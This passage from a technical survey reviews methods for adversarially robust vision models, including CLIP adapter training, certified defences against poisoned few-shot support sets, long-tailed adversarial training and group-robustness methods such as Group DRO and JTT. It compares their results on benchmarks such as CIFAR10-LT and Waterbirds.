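| 16 | AdvCLIP-LoRA | 67.0% | 54.7% | 57.6% |

The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness in adversarial training improves as labels are added. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 27 points with one image per class but by only six points with 16, and the gain in robustness is much larger with 16.

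AdvCLIP-LoRA's robust accuracies look too high. Prompt methods that also started from ordinary CLIP reached about 23% on ImageNet under PGD at 1/255, though with a slightly weaker encoder. AdvCLIP-LoRA also trains against an easier attack than the one used to test it. In training, it averages the gradient over a batch and adds the same change to every image, whereas PGD normally computes a separate change for each. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested only with FGSM and PGD, so gradient masking could explain part of the result.

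Adversarial training of adapters can also fail completely. Umrajkar (2025), in *DAC-LoRA*, trained adapters with four images per class against PGD of fixed strength. On two of four datasets, clean accuracy collapsed to about the level of random guessing. The proposed remedy is to start with weak attacks and strengthen them gradually. To measure how complete an attack is, DAC-LoRA uses the gap

c(x′) = ε · ‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

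where x is the clean image, x′ the attacked one and g the gradient of the loss at x′. The gap estimates how much further the attack could still raise the loss within its budget. In the two-feature example from the first section, it is 0.30 at the clean point, 0.14 after one PGD step and zero in the corner where the attack ends. DAC-LoRA stops each attack once the gap falls below a threshold, and lowers the threshold to zero during training.

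| Dataset | Fixed PGD, clean | Fixed PGD, robust | DAC-LoRA, clean | DAC-LoRA, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 82.6% | 61.0% | 94.2% | 72.9% |
| DTD (textures) | 37.6% | 19.5% | 55.2% | 31.4% |
| Oxford Pets | 4.8% | 3.2% | 82.0% | 44.5% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 1.1% | 1.1% | 71.9% | 37.8% |

The paper gives the attack budget as 8/255 in the text but 2/255 in a table with the same figures. The smaller value is more likely, because the paper's robust accuracies for ordinary LoRA are identical to those Ghiasvand and colleagues measured at ε = 2.

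With four images per class, DAC-LoRA's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 65.3%, 22.9%, 27.5% and 26.4% on the four datasets. Using 16 images per class lowered it to 60.8%, 22.5%, 21.5% and 26.2%. Both versions trained for 500 updates, so the 16-image version used each image less often, and longer training might change this result.

### Certified protection against poisoning

All these prompt and adapter methods defend against altered queries. Lai and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee for poisoned support sets. It builds on an earlier method, FCert, which measures the distance from the query to every support image of a class, discards the M smallest and M largest distances, and averages the rest. FCert uses this trimmed average in place of the average features of the class.

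In the example with five images per class, the query at 3.8 has distances of 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0 to class A and 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 to class B. With M = 1, the trimmed averages are 1.8 and 2.2, so the classifier correctly chooses A. An attacker who controls one image of class A does the most damage by replacing the smallest distance with a huge one, but trimming removes it and the average rises only to 1.9. An attacker who controls one image of class B can replace class B's largest distance with zero, but this lowers class B's average only to 2.1. Neither attack changes the label, so the classifier is certified against any single poisoned image.

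With M = 2, trimming leaves only the median distance, and the same query is certified against two poisoned images out of five. An attacker who controls three images of a class controls its median distance. With one image per class, there is nothing to trim, so this kind of guarantee is impossible.

Lai and colleagues' method, LeFCert, adds the class names. Its score for a class is

R = Σ p + λ · mean(q) · d(x, t)

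and the class with the lowest score wins. The p are the trimmed distances from the query to the support images. The q are the trimmed distances from the support images to the text features of the class name, and d(x, t) is the distance from the query x to the same text features t. The attacker cannot change d(x, t), which gives the classifier a fixed point of reference. A prediction is certified against T poisoned images if it passes a check for every way of dividing them between the predicted class and a rival. The highest score the attacker can cause for the predicted class must stay below the lowest score the attacker can cause for the rival.

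The attacker may know everything about the model and may replace up to T support images or their labels with anything. The guarantee does not cover altered queries, and it assumes that the encoders and class names are unchanged and that every class keeps K examples. A certified prediction will not change under such an attack but may still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only the queries that are both certified and correctly classified.

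With five classes and ten images per class, LeFCert had 98% clean accuracy on CIFAR-FS, a few-shot version of CIFAR-100, compared with 88% for FCert. On Tiered-ImageNet, its certified accuracy against three poisoned images was 92%, compared with FCert's 70%. Much of this advantage comes from the text, which FCert does not use. A classifier that used only the class names would ignore the support set and be immune to poisoning, so a support set is worth the risk only if it makes the classifier clearly more accurate than the class names alone would.

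Two variants certify more predictions by assuming a weaker attacker. One assumes a limit on how far each poisoned image can differ from the original. It applies randomised smoothing to the encoder, averaging features over noisy copies of the image so that a small change to the image changes the features only slightly. With a diffusion model to remove the noise, it reached 48% certified accuracy on Tiered-ImageNet against seven poisoned images, while the other methods had 0%. The comparison is uneven because the other methods allow for unlimited changes to each poisoned image.

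The other variant certifies a batch of queries together. An attacker has to choose one poisoned support set for all of them, and the set that does the most harm to one query may do little to another. With four poisoned images on CIFAR-FS, this variant reached a certified accuracy of 94%, compared with 37% for FCert, which assumes the worst support set for each query separately.

### Detecting defects from a few normal examples

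In few-shot anomaly detection, the support set contains only normal examples, such as four photographs of undamaged machine parts, and the detector has to find damaged ones. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) studied detectors built on DINOv2, a frozen self-supervised encoder. These detectors divide each image into patches and store the features of every patch from the normal images. They score each patch of a new image by the distance from its features to the nearest stored features, and score the whole image by averaging the top 1% of its patch scores.

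The nearest neighbour can change abruptly when the image changes, which makes the gradients too erratic for PGD. Khan and Krawczyk therefore trained a small network to predict the distances and attacked that network instead. The attack raises the scores of normal patches and lowers those of damaged ones. On MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products, 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 made the detector worse than guessing, because normal images tended to score higher than damaged ones.

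More reference photographs are unlikely to solve this on their own. Adding patches to the store can shorten the distance to the nearest neighbour but never lengthen it. That helps with normal images that the attack has pushed away from the store, but it also makes defects easier to hide.

Khan and Krawczyk propose a defence that leaves the encoder frozen and needs only the support images. It scores several copies of each test image, each shifted by a few pixels, and takes the median score, because an attack tuned to one division of the image into patches works less well on another. A small network, trained on clean, noisy and attacked versions of the support images, also moves altered features back towards normal ones. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a damaged image scores higher than a normal one. With four support images, the defence raised AUROC under attack by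 about 27 points on average over three datasets and lowered it on clean images by at most about three points. The defence also remained effective under adaptive attacks.

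## Adversarial training when some classes are rare

Only some classes in a long-tailed dataset have few examples, but the common classes make the rare ones even harder to classify. When the evidence in an image is weak, a classifier trained on such data tends to predict a common class, because that is usually right. Adversarial training strengthens this tendency because an attack weakens the evidence in every image.

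### How imbalance moves the boundary

*Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) works this out for two Gaussian classes. In the experiment, each input has two features, which average +1 in the common class and −1 in the rare class, with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear classifier adds the features and compares the sum with a threshold. The sum averages +2 for common examples and −2 for rare ones.

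With equal classes, the best threshold is 0. If the common class is five times as frequent, moving the threshold towards the rare class fixes more errors than it causes, and the best threshold for clean inputs is −0.8. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 moves the average sum of the rare class to −1 and that of the common class to +1. This makes the classes overlap more, so the best threshold under attack moves further in the same direction, to −1.6. Because this is below the rare class's attacked average of −1, most attacked rare examples get the wrong label.

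The paper's formula gives these robust accuracies:

| Common examples per rare example | Rare class, ordinary training | Rare class, adversarial training | Common class, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 67.8% | 58.6% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 33.3% | 96.7% |

At a ratio of 5, adversarial training still gives higher robust accuracy than ordinary training on data with the training proportions, 86.2% compared with 84.2%. On a test set with equal classes it does worse, 65.0% compared with 72.7%. The formula assumes that the learner knows both distributions exactly, so the unequal proportions alone cause this harm, and more data in the same proportions would not remove it.

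Cho and colleagues found the same reversal on long-tailed CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network withstood attacks on the tail classes better than an adversarially trained one. But they used an attack budget of only 2/255. In *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured 0% robust accuracy for an ordinary network at the usual 8/255, so Cho and colleagues' result doesn't justify skipping adversarial training.

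Real long-tailed datasets are also smaller than balanced ones, which harms robustness too. To separate the two effects, Wu and colleagues trained a network on a balanced dataset with as few images as the long-tailed one. It was less accurate in every class than a network trained on the full balanced dataset. With the long-tailed data, robust accuracy was higher in the head classes than with either balanced dataset, but it fell steadily from head to tail. The imbalance therefore causes harm that the shortage of images doesn't explain.

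### What the training loss leaves out

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, give an identity for the difference between the robust error on balanced data and the robust error that training minimises:

balanced error − training error = Σ (1/C − Pᵢ)(Rᵢ − R₁)

C is the number of classes, Pᵢ is the share of class i in the training data and Rᵢ is its robust error. Class 1 is the most common, and the sum runs over all the others. Suppose two classes make up 90% and 10% of the data and have robust errors of 40% and 80%. The training error is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 80% = 44%, while the error on a balanced test set is 60%. The identity gives the same 16-point gap, (0.5 − 0.1) × (80% − 40%).

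Training can widen this gap even as the training loss falls. If a change lowers error on the common class by one percentage point and raises it on the rare class by eight, the training error falls by 0.1 points but the balanced error rises by 3.5 points.

Zhao and colleagues found that attacked images from tail classes in CIFAR10-LT are often misclassified as head classes. Zhang and colleagues argue that this bias carries over into training. Each attack is designed to fool the current model, so a model that favours head classes also produces biased training examples.

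Most of the tests below use CIFAR10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 50. It has about 14,000 images, from 5,000 of aeroplanes, the largest class, down to 100 of trucks, the smallest. Papers define the tail differently, so their tail results are not comparable. Zhao and colleagues include the eight smallest classes, one of which is birds, with about 2,100 images, while Cho and colleagues include only trucks.

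### Correcting the class scores

The simplest remedy changes the loss. Balanced softmax multiplies each class's exponentiated score by the number of training images in that class:

L = − log [ n_y · exp(z_y) / Σᵢ nᵢ · exp(zᵢ) ]

Here zᵢ is the network's score for class i, nᵢ is the number of images in that class and y is the correct class. Multiplying by nᵢ is the same as adding log nᵢ to the score. Suppose there are two classes, one with 5,000 images and the other with 50. If the network gives both the same score for a rare image, the rare class gets a probability of 1/101 in the loss. To raise that to one half, the network has to score the rare class higher by log(5,000/50), or about 4.6.

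At test time the network uses its plain scores, without the handicap. Training has pushed these scores up for rare classes. This correction is right when all classes are equally common at test time. Test images with unequal class frequencies need a different correction, and rare groups within a class need methods that target worst-group accuracy.

Wu and colleagues combined more than a dozen corrections from ordinary long-tailed learning with adversarial training. Some of their CIFAR10-LT results were:

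| Correction | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 29.3% | 28.2% |
| Showing rare classes more often | 58.6% | 25.1% | 24.3% |
| Weighting rare classes more heavily | 64.3% | 34.5% | 29.0% |
| Rescaling the classifier's weights after training | 73.8% | 39.1% | 28.2% |
| Balanced softmax | 74.5% | 32.5% | 30.6% |

Clean accuracy is much easier to improve than robust accuracy. Balanced softmax raised clean accuracy by 12 points but robust accuracy under AutoAttack by only 2.4 points. Repeating rare images lowered both.

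Rescaling the weights seems to add ten points of robustness under PGD, but the gain disappears under AutoAttack. The first section showed how very large scores flatten the loss and stop PGD. Very small scores weaken PGD by making all the predicted probabilities nearly equal, so the attack no longer concentrates on the class that is easiest to reach. It pushes away from the correct class in the same average direction at every step, so taking many steps achieves little more than taking one.

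Wu and colleagues built their method, RoBal, from four parts. The first is a cosine classifier, which compares the directions of features and weights and ignores their lengths. The second is balanced softmax. The third is a margin that partly protects the head classes, because balanced softmax applies little penalty when their scores fall below those of rare classes. The fourth is the stability term from TRADES. RoBal reached 74.5% clean accuracy and 32.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

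Nearly all of RoBal's benefit came from balanced softmax. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) added RoBal's parts one at a time when training a smaller network, a ResNet-18. Under AutoAttack, plain adversarial training had 26.8% robust accuracy, while balanced softmax alone and full RoBal both had 29.5%. RoBal took almost twice as long to train and used almost twice the memory. Under PGD, RoBal scored four points higher than balanced softmax alone, but this lead came mostly from its cosine classifier, which shrinks the gradients that PGD uses. Adding that classifier to balanced softmax raised the PGD score by 2.8 points and lowered the AutoAttack score by one point.

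### More varied images

Yue and colleagues also found that the official RoBal code did not follow the learning-rate schedule in the RoBal paper. The code cut the rate again at every epoch after the 60th, until learning practically stopped. This hid the robust overfitting described for balanced data in an earlier section. With the published schedule, robust accuracy fell steadily late in training.

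Data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, reduces this overfitting. Strong augmentation had not been a substitute for extra images on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, but it clearly helped on CIFAR10-LT. Yue and colleagues added RandAugment, which picks from 14 alterations such as rotating an image or changing its colours, to balanced softmax. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 31.8% to 34.2% at the best point of training and from 27.0% to 33.4% at the end. With a larger network and a similar augmentation method, AutoAugment, the best result was 37.2%, compared with 30.5% for RoBal.

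The variety of alterations seems to matter more than any one of them. When each was used alone, only a change of contrast improved robustness, and three clearly harmed it. But adding those three to a set of 11 others raised robustness from 32.1% to 34.2%. The gain appeared at every imbalance ratio from 10 to 100 and was between 1 and 2.5 points.

### Learning from a balanced teacher

Cho and colleagues first train a separate network, the teacher, on a balanced version of the data. At a ratio of 50 they use 2,500 images per class, so they repeat each truck 25 times and discard half the aeroplanes. The teacher gets 30 epochs of PGD training. They then train the final network, the student, on the original long-tailed data with the loss

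balanced softmax loss on x′ + α · D( student(x′), teacher(x) )

where x is the clean image, x′ the attacked one and D a measure of how far the two predictions differ. The student thus learns to answer under attack as the teacher answers without one.

The teacher is a poor classifier overall. On CIFAR100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 10, it had 14.9% robust accuracy under PGD, less than a network trained with balanced softmax. On the ten rarest classes, it had 14.1%, compared with 12.4% for the balanced softmax network. It also produced better students than stronger teachers did. Its student had 22.4% robust accuracy overall and 17.9% on the rarest classes.

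On CIFAR10-LT, the student's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 34.3%, two points higher than with balanced softmax. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 20.3 points under PGD for trucks, the tail class. That gain is the difference between the student's 36.2% and RoBal's 15.9% at the end of training, when the competing methods had overfitted. When every method is stopped at its best point, the student leads RoBal by 3.8 points.

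Augmentation gives almost as much without a teacher, as the paper's CIFAR100-LT results show:

| Method | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Ten rarest classes, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced softmax | 15.7% | 12.4% |
| Balanced softmax with AutoAugment | 18.7% | 16.4% |
| Balanced teacher | 18.7% | 17.9% |
| Balanced teacher with AutoAugment | 20.1% | 18.0% |

The teacher cannot make up for a lack of variety in the training data. At an imbalance ratio of 50 on CIFAR100-LT, the rarest class has only ten images. The student's robust accuracy on the ten rarest classes in this setting was 5.2%, one percentage point higher than with balanced softmax.

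### Starting with clean images

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TAET*, change the schedule. They train on clean images for 40 epochs and only then begin adversarial training. The second stage uses a loss with three terms:

α · mean(L_c) + β · mean( (L_c − L̄)² ) + γ · Σ ( L_c / Σ L )²

L_c is the average loss on class c, L̄ is the mean of these class losses and Σ L is their sum. The first term counts every class equally, whatever its size. The other two grow when the losses are uneven. If two classes have losses of 1 and 3, the second term is 1 and the third is 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 0.625. If both losses are 2, these terms are 0 and 0.5. TAET therefore puts more weight on classes whose losses are currently high, whereas balanced softmax adjusts only for the number of images in each class.

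The clean stage added 7.2 points of clean accuracy and one point of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with adversarial training from the start. It also saves time, because clean epochs need no attacks.

Wang and colleagues report a large lead for TAET over balanced softmax. At an imbalance ratio of 10, TAET had 30.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 25.3% for balanced softmax. But they tested every network at the end of training, when balanced softmax has overfitted. Yue and colleagues had used early stopping and reported 39.1% for balanced softmax at the same ratio.

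The two papers also used different test sets. The percentages in *TAET* are consistent only with a long-tailed test set that has 1,000 aeroplanes and 100 trucks. Because of this imbalance, the paper averages accuracy across classes, which it calls balanced robustness. On the usual test set, where every class has 1,000 images, this average equals ordinary robust accuracy. Results for individual rare classes are uncertain because they have so few test images. Under PGD, TAET classifies 27% of trucks correctly and RoBal 20%, a difference of seven images.

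### Rare classes and hard classes

Some classes have low robust accuracy even when the data are balanced. Wu and colleagues trained a network on the full CIFAR-10 and found similar clean accuracy for all ten classes, but much lower robust accuracy for birds, cats and deer. The weakness persists in long-tailed data. Yue and colleagues found that cats were the least robust class on CIFAR10-LT, although the dataset has about 1,360 cat images and only 100 truck images.

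In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) trace this to similarity between classes. They trained one network to tell cats from four other kinds of animal and another to tell cats from four kinds of object, using the same cat images for both. Cats were the least robust class among the animals and the most robust among the objects. In tests with two classes, birds became more robust as the other class changed from deer to horses to trucks. Variation among the images within a class did not predict its robustness.

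Attacked images of hard classes are therefore misclassified as similar classes, such as cats as dogs, whereas attacked images of rare classes tend to be misclassified as common ones. The two problems need different remedies. Balanced softmax cannot help a class that is hard but common, and may even harm it by removing the advantage that cats, for example, have over trucks because they are more numerous.

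Researchers have mostly tried to help hard classes by reweighting the classes in the loss. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* reviews several such methods, including one that concentrates on the worst class and one that penalises differences in robust error between classes.

That 2025 review also covers methods that change each class's perturbation budget. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) criticises most of these approaches for setting the weights by intuition, with no guarantee that they are optimal. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) notes that improving the worst class's robustness tends to lower average robustness.

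### Different budgets for different classes

Adversarial training normally attacks every image with the same budget. A larger budget for one class pushes the decision boundary away from that class, because the network must correctly label a wider range of altered images. Researchers disagree about which classes should get the larger budgets.

*CFA* (2023), a method for balanced data, gives them to the classes that are already robust:

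ε_c = (λ + r_c) · ε

Here r_c is the current robust accuracy of class c, ε is the usual budget and λ is a constant. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 8/255, a class with 60% robust accuracy trains with a budget of 8.8/255, and a class with 10% trains with 4.8/255. The paper builds on the idea that the suitable attack strength differs between classes.

DAFA does the opposite by giving hard classes larger perturbation budgets and more weight in the loss. It lowers both mainly for the classes that resemble them. To help cats, for example, it lowers the budgets and weights of dogs and other animals more than those of ships.

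RobustLT, the method in *Taming the Long Tail*, goes by rarity. Its budget for class c is

ε_c = (1 − α) · ε + α · ε · √(log K_c) / mean of √(log K)

where K_c is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class c. The mean is over all training images, so the average budget stays at ε. With α = 0.5 on CIFAR10-LT, aeroplanes train at 4/255 and trucks at about 16/255.

Zhang and colleagues derive this rule from a Gaussian model in which the right pair of budgets can exactly cancel the effect of imbalance, but only if the classes are far enough apart. In the two-feature example above, budgets of 0.1 for the common class and 0.66 for the rare one move the threshold back to 0 when the common class is twice as frequent. When it is five times as frequent, the classes overlap too much for any pair of budgets to do this.

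RobustLT also raises all budgets gradually from zero during the first part of training, because the network and the attacks against it change quickly early on, which makes training unstable. If the increase takes too long, clean accuracy is high but robustness is lower. An α that is too large also lowers robustness.

*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* argues against larger budgets, at least for balanced data, because they can lower average clean and robust accuracy. It instead strengthens the attack with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which disturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. AWP improved performance on the weakest classes without changing the budget.

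### Strengthening selected boundaries

All the methods so far treat a class's errors alike, wherever they go. Confusion-geometry rebalancing (CGRm), the method of Zhao and colleagues, looks for the particular boundaries that attacked images cross. Every ten epochs, it attacks a subset of the training images and gives each pair of classes a score:

G(i, j) = P(i, j) · √(n_j / n_max) · A(i, j)

P(i, j) is the share of attacked images from class i that the network assigns to class j. The square root is larger when class j is common, and A(i, j) is larger when the two classes have similar features under attack. If the network assigns a rare class's attacked images equally often to a class of 5,000 images and a class of 100, and the rare class's features are equally similar to both, the pair with the larger class scores about seven times as high.

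For each class, CGRm keeps the three other classes with the highest scores. It adds a penalty whenever an attacked image's score for its correct class is not clearly above its score for one of these three. The rest of the method combines earlier ideas: balanced softmax on clean images, RobustLT's budgets, and a larger weight and stronger stability term for classes that do badly under attack.

When parts of CGRm were removed one at a time, with TRADES as the base method, balanced softmax, the oldest part, contributed most to robust accuracy on the tail of CIFAR10-LT. Removing it lowered tail robust accuracy from 27.1% to 20.5%, while removing the penalty on selected boundaries lowered it to 24.6%. Adding the penalty slightly lowered overall robust accuracy, from 35.4% to 34.9%.

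In *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) also work on how the classes are arranged. They penalise the network when an attacked training image's features stray too far from those of its class, and they encourage it to space all classes evenly. They prove that wider spacing guarantees a larger minimum margin under attack, and they report better robustness on rare classes in the standard long-tailed datasets.

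### How the defences compare

Zhao and colleagues tested most of these methods with the same type of network. The table gives their results for CIFAR10-LT at a ratio of 50, with the eight smallest classes as the tail. The last column is for TinyImageNet-LT, which has 200 classes and a ratio of 10. All robust accuracies are under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Tail robust accuracy | TinyImageNet-LT robust accuracy |
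|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 56.3% | 26.28% | 13.19% | 9.16% |
| PGD training with CFA | 57.1% | 29.76% | 16.31% | 11.96% |
| PGD training with RobustLT | 56.7% | 30.88% | 18.60% | 12.26% |
| PGD training with DAFA | 64.1% | 30.51% | 21.26% | 12.22% |
| Balanced softmax | 70.0% | 31.98% | 22.75% | 13.08% |
| TAET | 65.5% | 33.32% | 26.12% | 12.04% |
| RoBal | 72.4% | 33.47% | 26.71% | 12.28% |
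| PGD training with CGRm | 71.8% | 35.31% | 27.93% | 13.03% |

Every correction improves on plain PGD training, and the best ones double its robust accuracy on the tail classes. Changing only the budgets helps less than correcting the scores. CFA and RobustLT both help even though they shift the budgets in opposite directions, so the shift may not be the main reason they help. CFA also adjusts the stability term and how it averages the network's weights over time, and RobustLT raises its budgets gradually.

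The differences between the best methods are small. Zhao and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves and do not report how much results vary between runs. CGRm beats RoBal on the tail classes by 1.2 points under PGD and, with a larger network, by 0.6 points under AutoAttack. On TinyImageNet-LT, CGRm's robust accuracy is slightly lower than balanced softmax's overall but 0.4 points higher on the tail classes. TAET beats balanced softmax on CIFAR10-LT but not on TinyImageNet-LT.

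At least one entry in the paper looks like a copying error. For the larger network on TinyImageNet-LT, balanced softmax and RobustLT have the same four accuracies to the second decimal.

CGRm did much better when combined with AWP, reaching 40.7% robust accuracy overall and 36.4% on the tail, compared with 31.5% and 17.8% for AWP alone. The comparison did not include RoBal or balanced softmax combined with AWP, so it does not show how much of the advantage comes from CGRm. RobustLT had inconsistent results with AWP, raising tail robustness by nine points on one 18-layer network and lowering it slightly on a close variant.

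The table also omits balanced softmax with strong augmentation. Using a large network, Yue and colleagues measured its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 37.2%, and at 35.1% at the end of training. CGRm had 33.0% with PGD training and 37.4% with AWP, on a slightly smaller network. The training settings also differ, so these figures don't show which method is better. But balanced softmax and augmentation are simple and add little training time, so they are a reasonable starting point for long-tailed data.

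CIFAR10-LT may overstate how well all these methods work. Its classes are always in the same order of size, with ships and trucks the rarest, and neither class is hard when the data are balanced. If cats were the rarest class, they would be both rare and similar to other classes, and tail robustness would probably be lower.

Wang and colleagues ran one of the few tests on naturally imbalanced data. They used DermaMNIST, which contains 10,015 images of skin lesions with seven diagnoses, and whose largest class is about 59 times the size of its smallest. Averaged over the diagnoses, TAET had 48.4% clean accuracy and 21.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Balanced softmax had 48.6% and 21.0%, while TRADES had 18.9% and 10.5%. Random guessing would give 14.3%. TAET and balanced softmax, which both correct for imbalance, performed about equally well and far better than TRADES, which does not.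 No method was close to robust enough for a clinic to rely on.

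## Distribution shift across unequal groups with few group labels

A class with many training examples can still contain a rare group, such as the land birds over water in the first section. A model that relies on the background fails on that group even without an attack. A spurious correlation is a link between a label and an irrelevant feature, such as the background in this example.

The most direct remedies use group labels, which record the irrelevant feature (here the background) as well as the class. Few datasets include them, because someone has to suspect that the background is a problem and then label it in every image.

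### How a model learns the background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the standard dataset for this problem, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, list the size of each group:

| Group | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
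|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,225 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

A rule that classifies birds by background alone is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. On the test set, where each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, it is right half the time and misclassifies every waterbird on land.

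A large network also learns the 240 exceptions, but mostly by memorising them. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network until it classified every training image correctly, and its worst-group accuracy on the test set was only 60.0%. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulation to show how this can happen. Each input had a prominent spurious feature, a fainter feature that determined the class, and 1,200 noise features. The classifier used the spurious feature for most examples and recognised the exceptions by their noise. New exceptions had different noise, so the classifier got them wrong.

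Real networks do learn what the birds look like, but they can give the background too much weight in their decisions. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds and measured 73.8% worst-group accuracy. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Even a network that had seen no birds on mismatched backgrounds in training went from 38.4% to 94%.

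Most studies also use three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond celebrities from others, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" are much more common in the contradicting pairs. In CivilComments, the task is to find toxic online comments, which mention identities such as "female" or "Muslim" more often than harmless comments do.

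### Group DRO

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so 56 waterbirds on land have little influence on it. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of E_g [ L(θ; x, y) ]

E_g is the average over the training examples of group g. Minimizing the largest group loss protects the model against any change in the groups' shares, because the loss on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group losses and cannot exceed the largest of them.

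Switching abruptly from one worst group to another makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight q_g and adjust the weights gradually. At each step, the algorithm picks a group at random, draws an example from it and updates that group's weight:

q_g ← q_g · exp( η · L )

It then divides all the weights by their sum so they add up to 1 again, and updates the model with the example's gradient multiplied by q_g.

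For example, suppose all four groups start with a weight of 0.25, η is 0.1, and the algorithm draws a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. Its group's weight becomes 0.25 × e^0.2, or 0.305. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights then gives 0.289 for this group and 0.237 for each of the other three. If the other groups had losses of 0.1 and all losses stayed constant, ten draws from every group would raise the weight of waterbirds on land to 0.69.

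Group DRO improves little on ordinary training once the network fits every training example, because all the group losses are then close to zero. With standard settings and full training, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as for ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights to keep the network from fitting every example, so that the objective determines which groups it fits best. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 88.3% for Group DRO and 25.0% for ordinary training.

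Models still overfit small groups more than large ones. On Waterbirds with the weight penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

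### Just Train Twice

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method (JTT) that uses a network's mistakes instead:

1. Train an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs and list the training examples it misclassifies.
2. Train a second network on the same data, with every listed example repeated λ times.

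A network early in training relies on the easiest cues, so its mistakes should include many of the exceptions to those cues. On Waterbirds, the list of mistakes contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. This group made up 19% of the list but only 1.2% of the training set.

But more than half of the list consisted of waterbirds on water, a common group in the rarer class. Leaving them out lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so JTT works partly by balancing the classes. When Liu and colleagues swapped each listed image for a random one from the same group, accuracy was still 86%, so which images are on the list hardly matters as long as the mix of groups stays the same.

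The list has to stay fixed during the second round of training. In a variant that updated the list every ten epochs, accuracy fell to 77.1%.

JTT needs group labels only in the validation set, which is used to choose λ, the length of the first round and other settings. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images were enough to reach 86.9%, but a set of about 60, which included only about seven waterbirds on land, gave 76.0%.

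### Retraining the last layer

If a network already recognises birds and only gives the background too much weight, correcting the weights may be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer and train only the new layer on a small dataset with equal-sized groups.

Kirichenko and colleagues take this set from the validation data, keeping every example of the smallest group and reducing the other groups to the same size. For Waterbirds this leaves 133 images per group, or 532 in total. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, because there are few images compared with the number of features. They train it ten times on different random selections and average the weights.

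Another way to use a small group-labelled set is Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), a method from 2022. It learns to predict group labels from the validation set, assigns them to the training data and then trains with Group DRO. Kirichenko and colleagues compared worst-group accuracies for these methods, taking most of the figures from earlier papers:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
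|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| SSA | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

SSA and last-layer retraining come close to Group DRO without group labels in the training set. Both beat JTT on all four datasets, even though JTT needs group labels for the same validation data. This is a reason to train on those labels as well as use them to choose settings.

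The Waterbirds comparison with Group DRO favors last-layer retraining, which uses the validation set for retraining. That set contains 133 waterbirds on land, the rarest group, while the training set used by Group DRO contains only 56.

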